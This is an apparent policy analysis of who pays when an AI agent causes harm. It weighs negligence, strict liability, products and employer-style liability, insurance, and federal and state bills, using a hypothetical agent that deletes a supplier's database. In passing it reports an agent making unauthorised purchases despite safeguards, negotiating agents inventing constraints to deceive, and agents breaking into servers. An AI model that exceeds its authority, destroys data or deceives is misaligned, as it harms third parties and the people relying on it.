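- **Causation.** In a typical user's case, the product harms the person who was using it. The supplier has to account for the choices of the logistics firm.
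- **Financial loss.** A business customer whose agent fails may have a contract claim for lost income, subject to whatever limits it accepted. A supplier that has lost orders but suffered no damage to its property has no contract with the developer and, in many states, no negligence claim either.

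## Choosing a liability rule and deciding who pays

Many of the supplier's difficulties come from rules that a legislature can change. It can keep the negligence rule, treat AI agents as products, or make a company liable for its agent as an employer is for its employees. It can also treat developing powerful AI as so dangerous that the developer pays even for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. The choice affects how much a victim has to prove, how much a developer spends on safety, and who bears the losses that still occur.

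### Negligence

Suppose a developer plans to release an agent with a 5 percent chance of causing a $100 million loss to outsiders. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the amount, is $5 million. The developer can spend $2 million on monitoring and a confirmation step, which cut the probability to 1 percent and the expected loss to $1 million. Negligence law requires these precautions because they reduce the expected loss by $4 million, more than they cost. Judge Learned Hand set out this way of weighing costs against risks in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947).

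A developer that skips the precautions expects to pay $5 million in damages, so it has good reason to spend the $2 million on them. Even then, a 1 percent chance of disaster remains. If the disaster happens, the victims cannot show that the developer was careless, because it did everything the law required. The victims therefore bear the remaining $1 million of expected loss.

Agents sometimes get past reasonable-looking precautions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against unauthorized purchases. If a similar failure cost a stranger $3 million, OpenAI could point to those safeguards as evidence of care.

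A negligence claim also depends on what the plaintiff can find out. The developer's engineers may know that another $300,000 of testing would halve the remaining expected loss, saving $500,000. The testing is worth doing, but an outsider who doesn't know about it can't accuse the developer of skipping it. Courts also rarely ask whether a company should have released a product at all. If the agent will earn $2.5 million before safety costs, a careful developer makes $500,000 from it while exposing strangers to an expected loss of $1 million.

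Even so, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the liability rule for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build agents. He calls it the common law's most general and flexible cause of action. A negligence suit can be based on a skipped test, a poorly secured server or a rushed release, even if no legislature foresaw these failures.

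### Products liability

Under products liability, the supplier would have to prove a defect instead of carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes this as strict liability, in which courts do not consider how careful the maker was. That is true of manufacturing defects, such as one cracked bottle in a batch, but the defect in an agent will usually be in its design because every copy of a model is the same.

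An agent released without the $2 million precautions would fail the usual test for design defects, because a safer design was available at reasonable cost, but an agent released with them would probably pass. Victims would then bear the remaining $1 million, much as they do under negligence.

The supplier still gains something, because it doesn't need to find out who at the developer made which decisions. It does need an expert who can show that a safer agent was feasible. Developers have most reason to add the safeguards that such an expert would look for. The rule doesn't help victims who can't afford an expert, or any victim when nobody has yet found a safer design.

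### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity

Courts have long applied strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite. They ask mainly whether the activity is out of the ordinary and creates a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. If so, the victim only has to prove that the activity caused the harm, and that the harm was of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. In 1954 Washington's highest court refused to make a blasting company pay for a farmer's loss after the explosions frightened his mink into killing their young, because blasting is considered dangerous for the rock it throws, not for frightening animals.

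In the numerical example, the developer now expects to pay $5 million if it skips the precautions and $3 million if it takes them ($2 million for the precautions and $1 million in damages). It takes them, as it would under negligence, but it also pays for the harm that remains. It would also do the extra $300,000 of testing, because that would save it $500,000, and it would not release an agent that earns only $2.5 million.

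This rule also has problems. A judge may hesitate to treat an agent that clears a backlog of orders like dynamite, and a deleted database could fall outside the rule because it traditionally covers physical harm. A legislature can solve both by defining which activities and harms the rule covers. It should also decide whether to reduce the award when a victim left its server unprotected, because without a reduction, victims have less reason to protect their servers. Even with clear definitions, a developer may not have enough money to pay the award.

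### When the developer can't pay

A company can't pay more in damages than its assets and insurance cover. If the developer in the example has $30 million in total, a $100 million disaster costs it $30 million, and the victims go uncompensated for the other $70 million. The precautions reduce the probability of that $30 million loss by four percentage points, which saves the developer $1.2 million on average. They cost $2 million, so the developer won't take them, even under strict liability.

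The table gives the developer's expected costs under both rules, assuming that courts judge care accurately.

| Developer can pay | Rule | Cost if it skips precautions | Cost if it takes them | Its choice | Expected loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Negligence | $5 million | $2 million | Takes them | $1 million |
| $100 million | Strict liability | $5 million | $3 million | Takes them | None |
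| $45 million | Negligence | $2.25 million | $2 million | Takes them | $1 million |
| $45 million | Strict liability | $2.25 million | $2.45 million | Skips them | $2.75 million |
| $30 million | Negligence | $1.5 million | $2 million | Skips them | $3.5 million |
| $30 million | Strict liability | $1.5 million | $2.3 million | Skips them | $3.5 million |

The $45 million developer takes precautions under negligence but not under strict liability. Precautions free it from liability under negligence, whereas under strict liability it would pay for them and still owe damages if the disaster happened. Negligence gives the developer enough reason to take precautions once it can pay $40 million in damages, while strict liability does so only at $50 million. A legislature that adopts strict liability without making sure developers can pay may therefore get less safety from some of them.

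Character Technologies, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Its chief executive blamed legal and regulatory problems, among others, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company hopes to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the claims against it. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits, and injured people are usually paid after lenders that hold collateral.

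Compulsory insurance is the most direct remedy. If the risk is annual and we ignore the insurer's own costs, a $100 million policy would cost the developer about $5 million a year without the precautions and $1 million with them. Spending $2 million on the precautions would save the developer $4 million in premiums, however small its assets. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the precautions are in place. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, insurance weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions.

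The insurance that developers and their customers already have may not help much. Henson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, argues that injuries from AI-driven platforms reveal shortcomings in current coverage. The standard general liability policy for U.S. businesses doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property, so it probably wouldn't pay for the supplier's database. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording to exclude harm from generative AI.

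A legislature could use nuclear power as a model for covering losses too large for any single insurer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor operators buy private insurance and, after a large accident at any plant, contribute to a common pool. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also suggests mandatory insurance or pooled compensation funds for AI. Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have caused a disaster. The developer would then pay something for that risk while it still has money.

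### Making a company answer for its agent

Vicarious liability would avoid much of the argument about the developer's precautions, because an employer pays for an employee's tort no matter how well it trained that employee. The same rule for AI agents would give the developer reason to use any precaution that works, including those a court would never hear about.

But an AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so it can't commit a tort. Legal scholars disagree on how to fill this gap.

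Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would have the law create the missing duties by making agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. A court could then find that the agent itself had committed a tort, and the ordinary rule for employers would apply. *Law-Following AI*, a longer article from the same institute, compares this step with corporate personhood, which the law also had to invent.

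O'Keefe also describes a more modest option, the fictive approach, which judges an agent's action as if a human had taken it. This is easier to adopt and suits the supplier's case. He worries that the comparison will stop making sense as agents become less like people. For example, ten thousand copies of an agent might each send the supplier's server one harmless request in the same second and crash it. A person could lawfully send any one of those requests but couldn't send them all by hand. A fictive rule also can't enforce a law written only for AI, because no human could break such a law.

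The fictive approach still looks like the better starting point for a liability bill. It takes one sentence to draft and covers the break-ins that have caused the most concern. O'Keefe accepts that it could support employer-style liability, though he prefers to give agents actual duties.

Gervais and Nay think existing law can do more to assign responsibility. They see legal intent as a tool for that purpose, and note that courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. An agent's conduct, they argue, can likewise count as the conduct of the company behind it. They also argue that giving an agent more freedom should increase the company's exposure to liability, because a company that delegates discretion takes on the risk of how the agent uses that discretion. A broad system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its agent) would be treated like a broad job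 description.

They support this with an experiment in which two AI agents negotiated software licenses in 100 sessions. The agents invented budget limits and other constraints that were not in their instructions. This result makes it harder for a company to say that it could not have expected its agent to deceive anyone. The evidence is limited because the negotiations were simulated, and because an AI coding agent designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation with little human steering.

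Their theory works better for intent than for duty. A corporation has no mind, but it is a legal person with duties, and an AI agent is not. They can avoid this problem by treating the agent's act as the company's own, as if the company itself had entered the supplier's server. A court would still have to decide which company was responsible. Gervais and Nay divide responsibility among developers, deployers, integrators and users according to what each controls, so the supplier would have no obvious defendant to sue.

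Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, also finds that employer liability connects an agent to the business that deployed it, but that its reach to the company that trained the agent is unclear. Hilbert would look past the agent to the people who shaped it at five stages: setting the goal, training, deployment, the user's instruction, and later supervision. In the supplier's case, the developer may have rewarded the agent for speed without penalizing damage, while the logistics firm gave it more access than it needed. A court would ask whose decision mattered, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the blame.

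This gives a lawyer a useful list of people to investigate. But it is mostly a way to find fault, so it helps less when everyone was careful. Hilbert would partly make up for this by presuming a company at fault unless it proved that it took adequate care, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. Hilbert also overstates how far courts have gone. He describes *Mobley v. Workday* as holding a company liable for its hiring software, but the 2024 ruling only let the claim continue, on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software.

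Other scholars doubt that employment is the right comparison. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an agent's behavior, and that liability can't deter the agent itself. The point about deterrence is weaker, since the aim is to deter the company, which can retrain or withdraw the agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) compares an agent that drifts from its task with an employee on a personal errand, for whose acts an employer generally isn't liable. It also applies strict products liability to such drift, which would direct the victim's claim toward the maker. The supplier could answer that its database stood in the way of the assigned task, so the agent was still doing its job when it deleted the database.

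A legislature could also impose liability without requiring proof that the agent did wrong. Ayres and Balkin (2024) would hold the people and companies that use AI to objective standards of behavior, because AI has no intentions to examine. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain compare AI systems with dogs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. Like an AI system, a dog has no legal duties, but the law makes its owner pay for the harm it does. A statute that took this approach to AI would have to specify who counts as the owner.

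### Two model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published model bills for state legislatures that would enact two of these rules. One bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), imposes strict liability. It classifies developing, training and releasing the most powerful AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity. It applies to a developer that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and controls a model capable of catastrophic harm.

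Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect, but the harm would have to meet one of four thresholds: 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Separate incidents within twelve months could be combined to reach any of the first three. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury. The $100 million loss in the numerical example wouldn't qualify unless it significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, and the harm in the supplier's database case would be far too small.

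The draft's terminology needs fixing. Its rule on published models and its list of exempt companies refer to a "high-capability AI model", but the definitions state only what that term excludes. They define "frontier AI model" instead, and a defendant would argue that the two terms mean different things.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* sets no minimum loss. It classifies every frontier model as a product, including one that customers reach only over the internet, and the developer as its manufacturer. Courts would still apply the state's usual tests for a defect, but they would also consider factors such as testing before release and whether a person could realistically stop the model in time. The supplier could use the second factor to argue that nobody had a chance to prevent the deletion.

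The bill would also help the supplier get evidence. Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years after release. If relevant records were missing, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. But the bill covers only frontier models. It also doesn't define which losses count, so the usual limits on recovering purely financial losses could still defeat a claim for lost orders. Since victims must prove a defect, they would bear most of the remaining $1 million in the numerical example.

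### Dividing the loss among the companies involved

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear whether existing liability rules suit AI, partly because responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. A deployer may itself be at fault if it chooses an agent without checking how the agent works, or fails to supervise it, much as an employer can be negligent in hiring or supervising a person.

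Suppose a jury finds the developer 50 percent responsible for a $100 million loss, the logistics firm 30 percent, and a malicious user 20 percent. The user has disappeared. If each party pays only its own share, the victims collect $80 million. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $100 million from the developer. The developer can then demand $30 million from the logistics firm, in what is called a contribution claim, but the developer has to cover the user's $20 million itself.

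Joint liability protects victims, but it can be harsh on a deployer. If the developer is bankrupt, the logistics firm could owe all $100 million despite being only 30 percent at fault. Hilbert compares this to Superfund, the federal hazardous-waste cleanup law, under which one polluter sometimes pays the whole bill, as The Brighter Side of News notes. The ARCH Act avoids this result by applying joint liability only to frontier developers and exempting independent deployers and users. The products bill covers deployers and distributors, but only "to the extent" that their conduct caused the harm. A deployer would argue that this phrase limits its liability to its own share.

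**Altered and open-weight models.** McCabe writes in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that AI companies warn open-source models make responsibility harder to assign. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model and change it. A startup might remove the safety training and sell the result as a hacking agent.

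Under the products bill, the startup would replace the original developer as manufacturer only if the developer proved that the change was not reasonably foreseeable and caused the harm. People remove safety training from open models so often that the developer would struggle to prove the change was not reasonably foreseeable. The ARCH Act makes the developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving the published model or its descendants for five years after release. It doesn't make clear whether the developer could still be liable under the general rule after that.

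A good argument for treating publication this way is that a developer can fix or withdraw a model it hosts but can't recall copies that others have downloaded. However, it will also lead developers to publish fewer models, including ones that researchers and small companies would have used safely.

**Contracts.** A developer that has paid the supplier may be able to recover the money from its customer, the logistics firm, under a "solely responsible" clause like the one Dickinson Wright describes, or under an indemnity. An indemnity here is the customer's promise to cover such claims.

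Such deals can be sensible. An expert interviewed in UVA Today's *Q&A* says that negotiating over who bears liability is standard contract law. A large bank may understand its use of an agent better than the developer does, and it can ask for a lower price in return for taking the risk. But if the customer can't judge the risk, it will accept the clause for too small a discount. The developer then has less reason to spend $2 million on precautions, because the $4 million in savings goes to the customer.

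California's AB 316 bars deployers from blaming the AI's autonomy, so they have reason to seek an indemnity from the vendor and to check any cap on what the vendor would owe, as Mondaq notes. Both model bills would void clauses that make customers cover a frontier developer's liability under the bills, but would still let a developer promise to cover its customer's losses.

### Objections to stricter liability

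*Stricter liability will slow innovation.* The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in 2024 that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed, would punish developers and stifle innovation. The economic version of her argument is that a developer under strict liability pays for all the harm but doesn't receive all the benefit. The agent that earns $2.5 million might be worth another $3 million to its customers. Strict liability would keep it off the market, and society would lose more than it gained.

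The reply is that customers who gain so much can pay more. If the developer raises its price to cover the expected $1 million in damages, the people who benefit from the agent also pay for its accidents. Otherwise, strangers like the supplier subsidize the agent. Competition may limit price increases, but competitors selling in the same market would face the same rule.

Aviation is an encouraging precedent for strict liability. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* cites the law professor Bryan Choi, who notes that lawmakers imposed strict liability on early aviation. Many states made aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground regardless of fault, which protected people who had never chosen to fly. The industry grew anyway, and most of those states later returned to negligence as flying became safer.

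Haykel considers offering developers immunity if they accept measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. That might prevent some accidents, but on its own it would not compensate the supplier. Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation, which could pay the supplier quickly without a trial. Combining the two would address Li's concern better than immunity alone, provided that developers' payments into the compensation fund rise with the risks they create.

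Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, objects instead to designing a complete system in advance. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that nobody can foresee all the complications and that agency law should adapt step by step. Courts can adjust many details this way, but they have trouble applying employer liability to an AI agent that has no legal duties. A statute can settle that point and leave the rest to judges.

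*Small developers can't carry the burden.* Li also argued that budding coders and entrepreneurs can't predict every use of their models. The Future of Life Institute replies that its bills are aimed at a handful of companies. Its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says the products bill makes only frontier developers liable, not startups.

The bill's text doesn't support that. It also makes distributors and deployers liable if they contributed to the harm, and it defines a deployer as anyone who uses or integrates a frontier model. A ten-person startup that builds an agent on a frontier model would count as a deployer. The ARCH Act does exempt such companies.

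Exempting small developers also has a drawback, because they are the least able to pay for a disaster and so liability deters them least. Compulsory insurance works better than an exemption. A startup with a low-risk agent would pay a small premium, and one that can't afford the premium for a dangerous agent probably shouldn't release it.

One objection to liability is that it will lead to too many lawsuits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform has long opposed private rights to sue under privacy statutes, arguing that such suits benefit lawyers more than the people they represent. The same could happen under an AI statute that offered large awards for trivial harm.

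Strict liability would bring more claims but could make each one cheaper to litigate, since the parties would not need to argue over years of safety records. A legislature can also limit the number of claims by setting a minimum loss, as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does at $5,000. For now, the cost of suing is the bigger worry for victims with small losses.

*Users are best placed to prevent misuse.* In the debate over SB 1047, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and the motor's maker can't control which. Desai and Riedl (2026) give some technical support for looking beyond the developer. They argue that ordinary software engineering, especially the division between a program that makes a request and a server that accepts or rejects it, answers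 several concerns about agents. Having the deployer limit what its agent can request, or having the server reject a request, may prevent harm more cheaply than retraining the model.

The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* takes the opposite view, that placing liability mainly on developers costs society least. This position is strongest for failures in ordinary use, because an agent, unlike a motor, is trained by its developer to choose its own route to a goal, and one fix to the model protects every customer. It is weaker when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. The user should then bear most of the loss, and the developer can recover that share through contribution. If the user can't be found, either the developer or the supplier has to absorb it, and only the developer influenced what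 the agent could do.

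## Rival federal proposals and the draft's prospects

Senators have already proposed several of these rules in Congress. The AI LEAD Act and a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would treat AI systems as products. The AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the federal hacking statute to companies whose agents break into computers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits. None of these proposals has become law.

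| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | Blackburn draft | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Blackburn (R) | Lummis (R) |
| Who may sue | Individuals, classes of individuals, federal and state attorneys general | Federal and state attorneys general; probably victims | Injured claimants, state attorneys general | No new right to sue |
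| Whom | Developers; some deployers | Developers and operators of agents | Developers; some deployers | Shields developers; professionals stay responsible |
| On what showing | Carelessness, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect | Developer: no reasonable safeguards. Operator: knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage | Much the same as the AI LEAD Act | Shield fails if the developer did not publish the required information |
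| Which harms | Physical, property, financial, reputational, psychological | Damage or loss from hacking | Physical, property, financial, reputational, psychological | Harm from licensed professionals' use of AI |
| Effect on state law | Displaces only conflicting law; states may go further | Unclear | Keeps general law such as tort; displaces some conflicting rules | Replaces state liability rules for the uses it covers |
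| Status | Introduced September 2025; not passed | Announced October 2026; not passed | Discussion draft of March 2026 | Introduced June 2025; not passed |

### AI systems as products

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, is the most detailed of the four on liability. It covers almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it applies to chatbots as well as agents. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system.

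A plaintiff could win on any of four grounds: the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express promise about the product, or sold it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The developer would be liable on the last ground even if it had taken "all possible care" and had no contract with the plaintiff. The developer would also have to allow for misuse it could reasonably foresee.

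Much of this would help the supplier whose database a logistics firm's agent deleted. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so the developer could not argue that nobody designed the agent to delete whatever slowed it down. The bill also covers financial injury, so the economic loss rule would not bar the supplier's claim.

However, the supplier might not be allowed to sue. The AI LEAD Act gives the right to sue to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Elsewhere it uses "person", which it defines to include corporations. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in a statute on torture meant a human being, as it ordinarily does. An incorporated supplier therefore probably could not sue, though a self-employed one could. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the bill's findings mention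 harm to businesses and the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary describes a claim for "private actors". Replacing "individual" with "person" would fix it.

The bill is also unclear on whether the supplier must prove that a safer design was available. It requires this proof when a plaintiff alleges that a defective design made the system unreasonably dangerous, but the cross-reference is to the ground based on carelessness. The supplier would therefore argue that a strict liability claim does not need the proof, and the developer would answer that "unreasonably dangerous" is a strict liability term.

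A plaintiff does not have to show a safer design if the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not expressly define this term. A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects.

Under Durbin and Hawley's bill, strict liability depends on the system's condition "at the time of sale or distribution". An agent that a developer runs only in its own tests has not been sold or distributed, so its victims would probably have to prove carelessness. The bill predates the break-ins of 2026, several of which happened during testing.

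Deployers get generous treatment as long as the developer can pay. The logistics firm would be liable as a developer only if it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the firm from the case on request if the developer was a party and could cover the likely judgment. But if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach, the firm could owe everything the developer would have owed. The firm could then seek repayment from the developer, but that right would be worth little if the developer was bankrupt, so a business that licenses an agent from a struggling startup might take on more risk than it realizes.

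When both companies are at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused. The phrase is confusing because joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for the whole loss.

Victims would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, the act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier. Someone who learned of a break-in and its cause in July 2026 could sue until July 2030, if Congress had passed the bill by then. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* says that applying the act to earlier harm raises concerns about due process and fairness. The Supreme Court has ruled both for and against such laws. In 1976 it let Congress make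 coal companies pay for former miners' black lung disease, but in 1998 it struck down a similar charge as applied to one company that had left the coal business decades earlier.

The bill draws on ideas from different political camps. Leake and Andersson trace part of it to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators and businesses. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, endorses it.

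Blackburn probably took the liability rules in her draft, the Trump America AI Act, from the AI LEAD Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes rules that match that act's mix of negligence, warranty and strict liability, its exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, and its treatment of deployers that alter or misuse a system. The firm also notes that the draft incorporates other earlier bills.

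Blackburn's package differs mainly in its scope. It runs to nearly 300 pages, also covers copyright, child safety and the electricity costs of data centers, and would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. The repeal would do little for the supplier but could help people whom an AI system has defamed. The package's size also gives opponents more to object to.

Accounts differ on how Senator Blackburn's draft would affect state law. The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?* says it would override most state AI laws. Barnes & Thornburg point to a clause that preserves "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", which would cover an ordinary negligence suit. The clause is better evidence than The Fulcrum's general description, so the supplier could probably still sue under state law. PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'*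 (2026) says state attorneys general could also hold developers liable for defective systems.

### Hacking by agents

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, while other reports describe it only as announced.

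According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Knowledge would usually be easy to prove, since the large developers test their models' hacking skills and publish some of the results. The parties would instead argue about whether the safeguards were reasonable, much as in a negligence case.

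This seems stricter than what Hawley had promised two days before the announcement. In a newspaper article described in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he proposed liability for companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion". Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. A developer that overlooked a risk it had reason to know about might not be reckless but could still be liable under the bill as announced.

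The rule for operators, who run the agents, is harder to interpret. In MeriTalk's summary, an operator is liable if it knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" damage. If the bill uses the same words, a court would have to decide whether the agent or the operator had to be reckless. The supplier would want the court to judge the agent's conduct as if a person had done it. The logistics firm would argue that software can't be reckless and that its employees had only asked it to clear a backlog.

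Private victims may also be unable to recover damages. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop hacking by agents, and some are ready to use such powers. Florida's attorney general has already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Dickinson Wright reports. The supplier, however, wants damages. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already lets some victims sue, but not for negligent software design, and a developer would argue that missing safeguards fall under that exclusion. Unless the bill changes the exclusion or creates a separate claim, "civil liability" could mean mainly suits by governments.

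Murphy said that the heads of large AI companies would have to develop the technology responsibly "or face prison time". The threat of prison could deter executives who expect the company or its insurer to cover any damages. A prosecution would compensate the supplier only if a judge ordered a convicted defendant to repay victims. Prosecutors must also prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas a civil plaintiff only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

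The bill is much narrower than the AI LEAD Act. It would cover an agent that broke into the supplier's server, but not one that started a fire in a factory or gave dangerous medical advice. Congress could pass both, since a hacking statute with criminal penalties and a general products liability law serve different purposes.

### A shield for developers

Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act on June 12, 2025. It covers AI tools used by licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. A developer could claim immunity from certain civil suits if it published key design specifications and a model card, a document describing what a model can do and where it fails. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) reports that the bill would replace differing state rules with a single federal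 standard.

The reasoning is that a professional who knows a tool's limits can check its output. Suppose a radiologist uses an AI system and both miss a tumor. Under the bill, the patient would have a claim against the radiologist but might have none against the developer. Like the supplier, the patient is a third party who neither chose the system nor read its model card. This outcome is acceptable if the radiologist could have caught the error and has insurance. It is harder to defend if even a careful radiologist would have missed the error, because then it might be that neither the radiologist nor the developer has to pay.

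According to NBC News, the immunity would not protect developers that act recklessly or engage in willful misconduct, and the bill would not govern self-driving vehicles. The bill also would not cover the supplier's case unless a licensed professional had been using the agent for professional work.

### Bills that leave lawsuits to existing law

Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress are mostly about safety rules, but both could affect injury suits. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have preserved common-law remedies, "including product liability claims", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Federal and state attorneys general, not private plaintiffs, would have enforced the draft's own requirements. Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the preemption before introducing the Act, so there is little reason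 to think it would take away the supplier's state claims. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which does not list ordinary tort law among the laws affected. But if federal law displaces a state safety statute, that statute may no longer help a plaintiff prove negligence.

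### The administration's position

The White House published a framework for federal AI legislation on March 20, 2026, two days after Blackburn released her draft. The Fulcrum reports that in the framework, the White House opposed holding developers responsible when others misuse their tools and urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. In October, Treasury Secretary Bessent and former AI adviser Sacks favored relying on existing liability law.

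These positions are compatible in the supplier's case. The logistics firm gave its agent an ordinary task, so nobody misused it, and the developer could be liable without contradicting the March framework. The two positions conflict when a user deliberately uses an agent to harm someone. Existing products liability law can make a manufacturer pay for misuse it should have foreseen, and a jury often decides what was foreseeable. That is close to the open-ended liability the framework warned about. The administration would need Congress to change the law that Bessent and Sacks want to rely on in order to rule out such claims.

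President Trump has instead said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. In an October 9 statement on disclosing incidents, his AI task force also told developers to "remedy any and all harm", as Eastland reports, but it did not specify the consequences of refusing. A company might pay the supplier voluntarily to avoid trouble with the government, but if it didn't, the supplier would still need its own legal claim.

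Supporters of relying on existing law can also support a new statute. At a Senate hearing on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations and also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Trahan could make the same case to the White House. The CLAIM Act would fit the March framework better with an exception for deliberate misuse by users.

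### From discussion draft to law

Trahan's next formal step would be to introduce the bill in the House, which she can do without anyone's permission. No introduction date or comment deadline has been reported. If she revises the text as she did the June draft, companies and victims' groups that want changes have the best chance of getting them before she introduces the bill, while she can still make them on her own.

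After a bill is introduced, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees. The House Judiciary Committee handles legislation on court proceedings, so it would probably receive a bill that creates a federal right to sue. Energy and Commerce, where Trahan sits, handles interstate commerce and consumer protection and could receive part of the bill. If Judiciary takes the lead, she will have to persuade a committee on which she has no vote. A committee normally holds hearings and amends a bill before voting on whether to send it to the full House, but most bills never reach a committee vote.

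Trahan's June draft met resistance at this stage, including from her own party. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect it to get out of committee. Tech Policy Press reported that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Much of the wider criticism was about preemption. The CLAIM Act could provoke the same objection if it replaced state tort law, but Democrats would find it easier to support if it only added a federal claim.

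If the House passes the bill, the Senate must pass identical text, and opponents there can usually block a vote unless 60 senators agree to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes it. The CLAIM Act would have to complete all these steps by January 3, 2027, to become law in the current Congress, which is not realistic with Republicans still in control and only a few weeks left.

### What the midterms changed

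Democrats will hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats from January, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). If every member votes, a bill needs 218 votes to pass, so Trahan's could pass without Republican support even if 40 Democrats opposed it. She will probably keep her seat on Energy and Commerce, because minority members usually stay on a committee when their party takes control of it, as the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* explains. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to replace the Republican Brett Guthrie as the committee's chair, according to Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*.

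Passing the bill in the Senate will be much harder. Democrats and their independent allies will have 54 seats, according to Murray and Miranda's *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*, so they need six Republicans to reach 60 votes. Hawley is the obvious first one to ask, but Roll Call describes him as at odds with much of his party. At the September hearing, his Republican colleagues Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Democrats could change the rules to require only a simple majority, but their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, avoided a question about this after the election.

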